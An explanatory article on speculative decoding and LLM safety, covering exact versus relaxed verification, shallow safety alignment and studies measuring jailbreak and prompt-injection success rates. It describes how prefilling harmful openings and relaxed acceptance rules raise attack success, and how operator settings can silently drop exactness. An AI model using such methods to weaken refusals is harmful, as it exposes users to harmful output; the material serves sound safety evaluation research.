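# Safety and inference speed in LLM decoding: trade-offs and joint evaluation

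## What are speculative decoding and safety-aware decoding?

A large language model writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Decoding is the loop in which the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Speculative decoding speeds up this loop. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model, whose answers the user should receive, checks them all in one pass. Safety-aware decoding methods aim to keep harmful text out of the answer by changing the token probabilities or checking the text as the model generates it.

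Researchers have mostly studied speculative decoding and safety-aware decoding separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that work on speculative decoding has focused on speed and answer quality and largely neglected security. Yet both techniques act at the step where a token is chosen from a probability distribution, so each can interfere with the other.

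### Why generating one token at a time is slow

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model needs K runs, one after another, to produce K tokens. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) set out to remove this bottleneck.

For every token, the hardware has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculations. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, explain that the size of the model divided by the total memory bandwidth of the chips sets the minimum time per token in ordinary generation. They tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which needed 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 of Google's TPU v4 accelerators. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens takes about seven seconds.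 The processors are partly idle throughout, especially when the server handles few requests at once. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, still counts this underuse among the main problems of running language models.

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. Chen and colleagues observed that the target model can score a short run of existing tokens in roughly the time it takes to generate one. Once the hardware has loaded the parameters, it can use them for five positions as easily as for one. The stored record of earlier tokens (the "KV cache") is the same size regardless of how many candidates the model scores. Large models are also split across several chips, and with so few tokens, most of the time spent sending messages between chips is a fixed delay. This all holds for short drafts and small batches, but not when the server is already busy enough to use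 its arithmetic capacity.

### One round of speculative decoding

Here, q(x) is the probability the target model gives token x, and p(x) is the probability the draft model gives it. (Leviathan and colleagues swap the two letters.) A round with k drafted tokens runs as follows.

1. The draft model generates k tokens, one after another. Because it is small, this is quick.
2. The target model runs once over the text so far plus the k drafted tokens. That single pass yields k + 1 distributions, one for each drafted position and one for the position after the last.
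3. The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and keeps each with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). It always keeps a token that the target model rates at least as highly as the draft model does.
4. At the first rejection the system throws away that token and everything drafted after it. It draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is q(x) − p(x) wherever that difference is positive and zero elsewhere, rescaled to add up to 1.
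5. If all k tokens survive, the system draws one more from the last of the target's distributions.

Each round therefore produces between one and k + 1 tokens. Even with a useless draft model, speculative decoding needs no more target passes than ordinary decoding, although the time spent on drafting is wasted.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The target gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, while the draft gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When the draft proposes "yes", the system keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It always keeps "no" and "maybe". When it rejects "yes", it outputs "no" instead, because "no" is the only token that the target gives a higher probability than the draft does. Overall, the system outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which match the target's probabilities.

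The same rule works for any two distributions. Engineers call it exact or lossless verification because the output follows the target model's distribution, up to rounding errors in the hardware. Relaxed verification accepts more drafted tokens to gain speed but gives up that guarantee. Exact verification still works with sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, because the system applies these settings to the distributions before comparing them. In greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable token, so the system keeps a drafted token only if it is the target model's most probable token.

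### Why speed depends on agreement

The probability that a drafted token is accepted at a given position is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens x in the vocabulary. In the example, this is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. It also equals 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of disagreement equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. That distance is 0.2 in the example. The acceptance probability is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no token has a nonzero probability in both.

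Let a stand for the average of this acceptance rate, and let c be the time of one draft run as a fraction of one target run. The first drafted token survives with probability a, the second only if the first did too, hence a², and so on. With the one token that every round guarantees, the expected yield is 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, which equals (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a). The round costs k draft runs and one target run, or kc + 1 in units of a target run. Dividing yield by cost gives the formula that Leviathan and colleagues derived:

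speedup = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a)(kc + 1))

For four drafted tokens and a draft model that takes a twentieth of the target's time (k = 4, c = 0.05), it works out like this:

| Acceptance rate a | Expected tokens per round | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 3.41 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.93 |

A round takes as long as 1.2 target runs in every row. Only the agreement between the models changes, and it determines whether the technique nearly triples the speed or slows generation down. Shorter drafts reduce the slowdown. Leviathan and colleagues show that some draft length gives a speedup whenever a exceeds c. At a = 0.1, a single-token draft would still make generation about 5 percent faster.

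"Acceptance rate" can refer to two different quantities. In the formula, a is the probability that a drafted token is accepted if verification reaches its position. Zhang and colleagues define acceptance rate as the fraction of all drafted tokens that are accepted, which is lower because one rejection discards the rest of the draft. At a = 0.8 and k = 4, for example, the system keeps an average of 2.36 of the four drafted tokens, or 59 percent. A figure from their work therefore can't be used directly as a in the formula.

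The formula assumes that acceptances are independent and equally likely at every position, and that scoring k + 1 positions takes no longer than scoring one. Leviathan and colleagues tested its predictions on English-to-German translation with T5-XXL, a model of 11 billion parameters. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, the acceptance rate under greedy decoding was 0.75, and the measured speedup was 3.4, compared with a predicted 3.2. A draft model ten times larger had a higher acceptance rate, 0.82, but each of its runs took 11 percent of the target's time. The predicted speedup fell to 2.5 and the measured speedup to 1.7, so a larger draft model does not always make decoding faster. Most of the pairs they tried with a draft model around a hundred times smaller than the target had acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.9. Even a simple lookup table of word pairs reached 0.2, enough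 for a speedup of about 1.25 because the table takes almost no time to consult.

Agreement also varies with the text. Chen and colleagues paired Chinchilla with one draft model and got a speedup of 1.92 on news summaries and 2.46 on programming problems, both with sampled rather than greedy output. They suspect that code is easier to draft because much of it is routine. Zhang and colleagues found smaller speedups on prompts written to provoke harmful answers than on school mathematics problems. With exact speculative decoding, the speedup fell from 1.81 on the mathematics problems to 1.05 on the harmful prompts for a pair of Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and from 1.76 to 1.33 for a pair of Llama 3 models. The formula would predict such a drop if the draft model tends to comply where the target refuses, though shorter answers might also contribute.

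Longer drafts do not make up for a draft model that matches the target model poorly, because later tokens are accepted less and less often and each one adds drafting time. On the news summaries, Chen and colleagues found that a draft length of three worked best. Rejected tokens also waste computation. Leviathan and colleagues calculated that, ignoring the draft model's overhead, drafting five tokens at a = 0.8 can make decoding 3.69 times as fast but takes 63 percent more operations. The speedup is worth the extra operations when the processor is otherwise idle, but not when the server is full.

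### Where speculative decoding is in use

Speculative decoding has been in commercial use for some time. Google researchers Lacombe and Grootendorst (2026) announced drafters that make Gemma 4 models up to three times faster, and Zhang and colleagues cite Google's report that it also uses speculative decoding in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine. Google Cloud's *From research to production* describes a speedup of roughly two to three times from EAGLE-3 on the Vertex AI platform. EAGLE-3 replaces the separate draft model with a small "head" that is attached to the target model's internal layers and is only 2 to 5 percent of the target's size.

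Anyone who runs an open model can also use speculative decoding through standard serving software. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation covers EAGLE, separate draft models, multi-token prediction (extra components in the target model that predict several tokens ahead) and n-gram methods that copy likely continuations from earlier text. It recommends the technique for services with low to medium traffic. SGLang, another open-source engine, publishes a benchmark in which EAGLE-3 speeds up a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters from 158 to 373 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* documentation for TensorRT-LLM warns that gains appear only at low batch sizes, and that a draft model trained with a different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) from the target model's will have almost all its tokens rejected, which slows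 the system down.

The developers reported these figures themselves, from settings that favour the method. The configuration options are more relevant to safety, because they let an operator give up exact verification without changing the model. SGLang sets its acceptance thresholds to 1.0 by default, but an operator can lower them to accept more draft tokens. NVIDIA offers a relaxed acceptance mode for the "thinking" phase of reasoning models, the text a model writes before its final answer.

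### Jailbreaks, refusals and how researchers count them

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests as part of safety alignment. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection targets applications built around a model. An attacker supplies instructions that conflict with the application's task, either directly in the prompt or hidden in a web page, document or tool output that the model reads. When the instructions are hidden this way, the user may have no part in the attack.

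The usual measure of either threat is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. For jailbreaks, that outcome is output judged harmful, so a lower ASR is safer. The rate depends on the choice of prompts and judge. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, for example, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. They called the share of harmful answers the ASR in tests with an attack and the harmfulness rate in tests without one.

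A system that refuses every prompt gets a perfect ASR, so evaluations also need the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the system turns down. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) met this danger in practice. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, they tried to steer a large model with the probabilities of a small, safety-trained one, but a strong setting damaged the large model's usefulness and a weak one gave too little protection.

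### Why the first few tokens matter

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model's openings were just as uniform. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1 percent, because the model had learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that opening continues.

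Conversely, when Qi and colleagues fixed the opening tokens of the answer to the start of a harmful text, the safety-trained models' ASR rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the fixed stretch grew longer. They also compared the trained and untrained models at each token position in harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, a pattern the researchers named shallow safety alignment. They argue that training allows this shortcut because human examples hardly ever show a refusal that starts partway through a harmful answer, and because a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces the text that later training would penalise.

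The models in these experiments are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but bases this on Qi and colleagues' work. The experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggest that this description is incomplete. Researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the further into the answer they placed it. The model may therefore carry a usable danger signal long after its visible behaviour has stopped reflecting it.

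The first round of speculative decoding, in which the draft model already proposes tokens, tends to determine whether the model refuses a request. If the draft model proposes four tokens, that round produces up to five, about the length of "I cannot fulfill your request".

### Where a defence can act

A defence can step in at four points between the user's request and the answer.

- **The prompt.** The system screens the request for signs of an attack, rephrases it, or adds a reminder to behave responsibly.
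- **The token probabilities.** The system raises the probability of safe continuations and lowers that of harmful ones before it draws a token. SafeDecoding, a well-known example, does this for the first few tokens with the help of a safety-trained copy of the model.
- **The partial output.** A monitor assesses candidate tokens or the unfinished answer, and the system can then change course or stop.
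- **The finished output.** A second model reads the complete answer and blocks it if it is harmful.

Decoding-time defences act at the two middle points, during generation, and leave the target model's parameters unchanged. Checks on the prompt or the finished answer run outside the decoding loop and mostly add delay before or after it. A check on the finished answer also prevents the user from reading the text as it is generated.

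A defence inside the decoding loop conflicts with speculative decoding. If it changes the target model's probabilities, the draft model has to match a distribution it wasn't chosen for. If this lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.5, the speedup falls from 2.8 to 1.6 (see the table above), before counting the defence's own computation. Wang and colleagues note that most defences of this type also need at least one pass of the large model for every output token, which speculative decoding is designed to avoid.

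One question is whether speculative decoding changes how safe the answers are, since a smaller and perhaps less safe model proposes the tokens that determine whether the answer is a refusal. Another is whether a safety defence removes the speedup, which depends on the two models agreeing, by making them agree less often.

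## Does exact speculative decoding change how safe a model is?

In theory, exact speculative decoding doesn't change how safe a model is. A short algebraic proof shows that, under exact verification, the draft model has no effect on the probability of any answer, even if it would comply with every harmful request on its own. The evidence so far mostly suggests that real serving software behaves as the theory predicts, with one unexplained exception.

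### Why an unsafe draft model does not make the output unsafe

As before, p(x) is the draft model's probability for token x and q(x) is the target's. Token x can reach the output in two ways.

- The draft model proposes x and the system keeps it. The probability of this is p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)).
- The system rejects whatever the draft model proposed and draws x as the replacement. A rejection has probability 1 − Σ min(p, q), summed over all tokens. Because the target's probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ max(0, q − p), which is exactly the number that rescales the leftover distribution. The two cancel, leaving max(0, q(x) − p(x)).

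The total probability of outputting x is min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, q(x) − p(x)). If q(x) is larger, this is p(x) + q(x) − p(x) = q(x). If p(x) is larger, it is q(x) + 0 = q(x). Either way, x has the same probability as under the target model.

Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether the model complies with or refuses a harmful request. The draft model complies with probability 0.6, and the target model complies with probability 0.1.

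| First token | Draft | Target | Drafted and kept | Drawn as replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × (0.1/0.6) = 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The output complies one time in ten, just like the target model alone. The system rejects half of the draft model's first tokens, so an unsafe draft model slows decoding without making the output less safe.

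The proof applies at every position, so each token has the target model's probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the target's probability for the whole answer. Attack success rate, over-refusal rate and answer quality depend only on the text, so their expected values stay the same.

Exact speculative decoding therefore also offers no protection. If a jailbreak raises the target model's probability of complying to 0.7, the output complies with probability 0.7, no matter how often the draft model would refuse.

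### A test at temperature zero

Temperature zero means greedy decoding, so exact verification should reproduce the target model's text character for character. Kadadekar (2026) tested whether vLLM 0.19 does this in the preprint *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*. The target models were all small (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B), and each was paired with a smaller draft model from its own family.

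The 953 prompts included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and 120 jailbreak prompts. The rest tested social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Fixed text-matching rules classified the answers, for example as refusals or non-refusals. The core of the study has 16,783 outputs, including baseline runs and a sweep over draft lengths, but only 2,859 pairs of outputs directly compare the target model alone with strict speculative decoding.

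Of those pairs, 90.66 percent were identical to the byte. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Scoring several tokens in one pass changes the order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

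Only 10 of the 267 differences changed the safety classification. This count is more informative than the study's formal statistics. Safety tests made up 1,404 of the pairs, so even if all ten changes had been for the worse, the overall safety score would have dropped by 0.7 percentage points.

Kadadekar also replaced the Llama draft model with a version trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, the ordinary draft model refused 93 percent of AdvBench requests and the altered one refused 2 percent. With either model drafting, the full system refused 79 percent, the same as the target model alone. All 4,006 outputs were the same whichever draft model was used. A draft model compressed to 4-bit numbers also left every output unchanged.

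The perfect match is slightly surprising. A different draft model changes where rejections occur and therefore how the system groups tokens into passes, which should itself cause some rounding differences. The acceptance rate would be a useful cross-check, since it should drop sharply on harmful prompts with the altered draft model. The study logged acceptance rates but doesn't report them side by side for the two draft models.

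### What the statistics can and cannot establish

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that two systems are equally safe, because it can miss a real difference when there are too few prompts. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as a margin the researcher chooses, here 3 percentage points. In the "two one-sided tests" (TOST) procedure, one test has to rule out that speculative decoding scores 3 or more points higher, and the other that it scores 3 or more points lower. The researcher can call the systems equivalent within the margin only if both tests succeed.

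Kadadekar combines this with Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates being compared, such as refusal rates with and without speculative decoding. The transformation gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 53 percent gives an h of 0.06, while a rise from 95 to 98 percent gives 0.17. The larger value is reasonable because the second rise cuts the share of failures by more than half, from 5 to 2 percent. By convention, values below 0.2 count as trivial.

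The largest h for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, and it came from a change of number format rather than from speculative decoding itself. Refusals fell from 79 to 78 percent when Kadadekar reran the experiment in bf16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the fp16 used in the core runs. Every AdvBench comparison in fp16 gave an h of exactly zero. The largest h across all the safety tests was 0.054, which also came from the change of format.

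The equivalence tests are less convincing. Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 core comparisons passed, as did all nine in the bf16 rerun. One of those nine has a gap of 2.7 points on the 120 jailbreak prompts. Ruling out a true gap of 3 points after observing 2.7 would require a standard error below 0.2 points, but with 120 prompts it is at least 1.5. The reported passes are best read as showing only that the observed differences were smaller than 3 points. Kadadekar attributes the two failures to perfect scores on general-knowledge questions, but such scores are hard to believe for models this small.

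By the study's own estimate, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the pair of models. Kadadekar also set the cutoff for h at 0.1 after seeing the results, and calls this a weakness. The choice makes little difference here because the results would pass under almost any cutoff.

The expansion of 48,072 outputs adds less than its size suggests. Half of them come from repeating the core experiments with two random seeds, which have no effect when the model always picks its top token. Another 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which refused 83.9 percent of AdvBench requests with speculative decoding. Kadadekar never ran that model without speculative decoding, so the figure has no baseline. The study also did not test temperatures above zero or methods such as EAGLE, which are common in commercial services.

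### Is vLLM's "probabilistic" setting a relaxed one?

Kadadekar ran the comparisons under two vLLM settings, "strict" and "probabilistic", and describes "probabilistic" as typical acceptance. Typical acceptance is a form of relaxed verification that keeps a drafted token if it is plausible enough under the target model. If that description were correct, the lack of any safety difference might seem to show that at least one relaxed method doesn't change safety.

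vLLM's own material suggests that the label is wrong. vLLM states in its code documentation that its sampler strictly follows the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues, which is exact. A proposed correction to the software by the contributor bedeks (2026), *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, points in the same direction. It passes the draft model's probabilities to the sampler when an operator selects "probabilistic". The exact rule needs those probabilities to calculate q(x)/p(x), whereas a rule that only asks how plausible the target finds a token does not. "Probabilistic" is therefore most likely the exact rule described above. Modular, which makes another serving system, lists typical acceptance as a separate strategy from "residual" sampling.

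The distinction between the two rules hardly matters at temperature zero because, as Kadadekar notes, both then accept little except the target model's top token. The result does not cover the more permissive rules that Zhang and colleagues tested, some of which weakened safety considerably even at temperature zero.

### Larger models and stronger attacks

Two other studies include exact speculative decoding as a baseline, on larger models. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model against seven jailbreak attacks, using 100 prompts for six of them and 50 for the other. Zhang and colleagues used 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections. They report how much of the gap between the draft and target models' scores each method preserves, and the table shows those figures converted back into attack success rates.

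| Study and target model | Attack | ASR, target alone | ASR, exact speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Jailbreak, average of seven | 65% | 65% |
| Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 70B | Jailbreak, average of seven | 51% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 8.5% | 15.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Prompt injection | 18.0% | 24.7% |
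| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt injection | 17.0% | 18.3% |

The figures from Xu and colleagues fit the theory well. No attack's success rate differed by more than 3 points, and the differences went in both directions. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen draft model with a 4-billion-parameter one left the average success rate at 65 percent. These attacks succeed about half the time or more, so their success rates had plenty of room to rise or fall. In Kadadekar's study, the Qwen models refused 97 or 98 percent of AdvBench requests, so their refusal rates had little room to rise. With 650 prompts per model, though, a true difference of a few points could still go unnoticed.

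In Zhang and colleagues' Llama test, the jailbreak success rate almost doubled, even though the method should have reproduced the target's text. The net change of about 15 answers out of 200 is far more than the 10 in 1,404 that Kadadekar observed, so rounding on that scale can't explain it. The paper doesn't give a cause. The team processed 32 requests at a time, which could add further rounding differences, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which may grade nearly identical answers differently. Their implementation might also depart from the exact rule somewhere. Scores on programming problems fell too, by about 2 points for both models, so the cause may not be specific to safety.

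### What can break the guarantee

Rounding is the one departure from exactness that developers openly accept. vLLM's documentation describes speculative decoding as lossless only up to the precision of the hardware. When Kadadekar changed the rounding by switching from fp16 to bf16, only 36 to 53 percent of outputs stayed identical. Most of the changes were synonyms and rephrasings, and none of the 600 that Kadadekar inspected turned a refusal into an answer. Rounding has no obvious bias towards compliance over refusal, so its effects should roughly cancel out over many prompts. An individual answer can still flip if the target model gives nearly equal probabilities to a first word that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer.

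Programming errors are harder to predict. The fault that bedeks set out to fix left the sampler without the draft model's probabilities, so it used a fallback. If a fallback sets the draft probability p(x) to 1 for each proposed token, the output still follows the target, and the acceptance rate in the example above only falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Other mistakes would affect safety. If a sampler drew its replacements from the target's full distribution instead of the leftover one, the output would comply with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 for the target.

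No test at temperature zero could reveal that mistake, because both distributions then contain only the target's top token. Kadadekar's comparison doesn't go beyond temperature zero, so it can't rule the mistake out. vLLM has an automated test that checks whether the sampler's output converges to the target's distribution, and another for greedy decoding, but neither checks the safety of a particular pair of models in service.

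An operator can also give up exactness through a setting without the user knowing, as with the SGLang and NVIDIA options mentioned earlier. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* documentation includes a similar switch, which is off by default. vLLM offers a "synthetic" mode that aims for an acceptance rate chosen in advance. To reach an arbitrary rate, the system has to keep or reject tokens regardless of what the exact rule would decide. An operator who left this mode on after a speed test would therefore lose the guarantee of exactness, although the output would still look like ordinary text from the target model.

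## What happens to safety when verification is relaxed for more speed?

Relaxed verification weakens resistance to attacks more than it weakens answer quality, according to the first study to measure both. Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules. On average, attacks succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than under exact verification, while scores on programming and mathematics problems fell by about 3 points. Some rules did much less damage than others, and the difference between the safety and quality losses is less clear with larger target models.

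### Why developers relax verification

Exact verification rejects many harmless tokens. If the draft model writes "big" where the target model would have written "large", the system may discard that word and everything drafted after it, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a reader. *Training-Free Loosely Speculative Decoding* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even human-written text had a low acceptance rate when used as the draft.

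Exact verification also leaves the operator no way to gain more speed once they have found the best draft length, as *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (Holsman, Huang and Dhingra, 2025) argues. With the paper's relaxed rule, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model drafting for a 70-billion-parameter one went from 13.5 to 19.5 tokens per second on general-knowledge questions, while accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.1 percent. On school mathematics, a mild setting was 16 percent faster than exact verification with no loss of accuracy. Some systems, such as SpecReason, go further and judge whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

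### How the relaxed rules decide what to keep

In the earlier example, the draft model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.6. The target model complies with probability 0.1, and so does decoding with exact verification. As before, p is the draft model's probability for a token and q is the target's.

LossySD, as Zhang and colleagues define it, adds a constant e to the exact rule and keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, q/p + e). With e = 0.3, it keeps "comply" with probability 0.1/0.6 + 0.3 = 0.467. The draft model proposes "comply" 60 percent of the time, so the output complies with probability 0.6 × 0.467 = 0.28, nearly three times the target's rate of 0.1. In return, the acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.68. If every position were like this one, and draft length and drafting time were the same as in the earlier speedup table, the speedup would be 2.23 instead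 of 1.61.

The extra 0.18 is e × p, so it depends on the draft model's probability of complying, not the target's. Even if the target never complied, the output would still comply with probability 0.18. The more common relaxed rule doesn't have this flaw. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) gives it as min(1, q/((1 − α)p)), where α is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how lenient the check is. Because this rule multiplies instead of adding, no token can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as under the target. With α = 0.3, the output in the example complies with probability 0.14, and if the target never complies, the output never does either.

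That ceiling also protects answer quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) added only the ceiling to a rule that blends the two models' probabilities. The system then solved 75 to 76 percent of a set of programming problems, about as many as with exact verification. Without the ceiling, it accepted more tokens per round but solved only 50 to 66 percent. The paper reports no safety tests, but the result suggests that Zhang and colleagues' LossySD figures may overstate the danger of the multiplicative version.

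FSD, the rule that Holsman and colleagues propose, accepts or rejects a drafted token based on how close the draft and target distributions are at that position, regardless of which token the draft model picked. Closeness is usually measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. If the divergence is below a threshold, the system keeps the drafted token. Otherwise it draws a new one from the target's distribution. In the example, the divergence is about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave the chance of complying at 0.1, while a threshold of 0.2 would raise it to the draft model's 0.6. Holsman and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a whole answer can drift, but they note that the damage also depends on which tokens the two models assign different probabilities.

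*MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a drafted token that is the target model's second choice if it nearly ties with the first. This means that its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is more than 90 percent of the first choice's. MARS replaces any other drafted token that doesn't match the first choice with the first choice.

Two tokens with similar logits can have very different probabilities, because their relative probability depends on the difference between the logits, not the ratio. Logits of 30 and 27.3 pass MARS's test, but the first token is 15 times as likely as the second. In the example, refusing is nine times as likely as complying, which corresponds to a logit difference of 2.2. MARS would treat that as a tie whenever the top logit is above 22, and the output would then be compliant with probability 0.6. Below 22, the output would always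 be a refusal. Song and colleagues show that the tokens MARS accepts span the full range of probability ratios. They consider this a strength because they think probabilities exaggerate the model's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested three more rules:

- BiLD, from *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023), rejects drafted tokens that are too far from the large model's own prediction.
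- SpecCascade, from Narasimhan and colleagues, lets the draft model decide wherever it is about as confident as the target, even if the two are confident about different tokens.
- FLy, from Li and colleagues, keeps a mismatched token if the target was uncertain at that point and agrees with the next several drafted tokens.

FLy relies on the target model to disagree with the draft soon after a bad token. A model whose safety training mainly affects its first few tokens may not do so once a harmful answer has begun.

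### What the measurements found

Zhang and colleagues used the same Qwen3 and Llama 3 pairs, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model, and the same attack prompts as for exact verification. They drew the jailbreak prompts from four public collections and built the prompt injections from five attack strategies. They measured quality on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They ran each rule at a range of settings, from cautious to aggressive, at temperature zero.

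To compare such different tests, they calculate a performance retention rate:

retention = (x − draft) / (target − draft)

Here x is the system's score, and "draft" and "target" are the scores of the two models on their own. A retention rate of 1 means the system does as well as the target model, and 0 means it does no better than the draft model. On attack tests, the score is the share of attacks that fail. The table gives the average retention of the six relaxed rules, converted back into ordinary scores.

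| Test | Models | Draft alone | Target alone | Relaxed, average | Retention, exact | Retention, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | Qwen3 | 19.5% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 1.019 | 0.782 |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Llama 3 | 10.5% | 91.5% | 65.7% | 0.909 | 0.682 |
| Injections resisted | Qwen3 | 3.0% | 82.0% | 58.3% | 0.915 | 0.700 |
| Injections resisted | Llama 3 | 6.0% | 83.0% | 64.1% | 0.983 | 0.755 |
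| HumanEval solved | Qwen3 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 79.6% | 0.947 | 0.874 |
| HumanEval solved | Llama 3 | 42.7% | 70.1% | 65.0% | 0.933 | 0.814 |
| GSM8K solved | Qwen3 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| GSM8K solved | Llama 3 | 41.0% | 82.0% | 78.5% | 0.976 | 0.915 |

For Llama 3, relaxed verification raised the jailbreak success rate from 8.5 percent for the target model alone to 34.3 percent. The system still resisted far more attacks than the draft model would have alone. The mathematics score fell by 3.5 points, so an operator who checked only that score might have thought the faster setting was safe to use.

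The team also tested the Qwen pair on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks that contain planted instructions meant to divert it. The score is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes under attack. The target model scored 26.4 percent and the draft model 7.8 percent. The average retention of 0.696 corresponds to a score of 20.7 percent. BiLD almost matched the target, while SpecCascade scored only about 11 percent. An agent can fail either by following the attacker or by being bad at the task, so the score reflects both security and ability. The paper gives no AgentDojo result for exact verification, so it's hard to say how much of the loss is due to relaxation.

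### Is safety really more fragile than quality?

Exact verification should have a retention rate of 1 on every test, but its lowest measured rate is 0.909, in the unexplained Llama jailbreak result described earlier. Differences of up to about 0.09 may therefore mean little. The Llama models are also only 27 points apart on HumanEval, so one problem changes the retention rate by 0.022, while one jailbreak prompt changes it by 0.006.

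Safety still falls more than quality when exact verification is the baseline. Relaxing the verification rule lowers the retention rate by 0.22 to 0.24 on all four attack tests and by 0.06 to 0.12 on the four quality tests. The difference is even larger in ordinary scores, which fall by about 17 points on the attack tests and 3 on the quality tests. Part of that difference comes from the draft models, which have almost no resistance to attacks but can solve around half the mathematics problems, so relying on them more lowers mathematics scores less. The retention rate corrects for this, and by that measure attack resistance still falls nearly three times as much as quality.

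Averaging over both pairs of models shows how much the rules differ:

| Rule | Retention, attacks | Retention, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MARS | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| FLy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| FSD | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| LossySD | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| BiLD | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| SpecCascade | 0.62 | 0.81 |

All six methods lose more on attacks than on quality. MARS loses the least, probably because it accepts nothing below the target's second choice, but its speedup on the Qwen pair is only 1.13 on attack prompts, compared with 1.05 for exact verification. The ranking also differs between Qwen and Llama. On jailbreak prompts with Qwen, FSD and SpecCascade were equally fast, but FSD retained 0.927 and SpecCascade 0.566. With Llama, FSD did slightly worse than SpecCascade.

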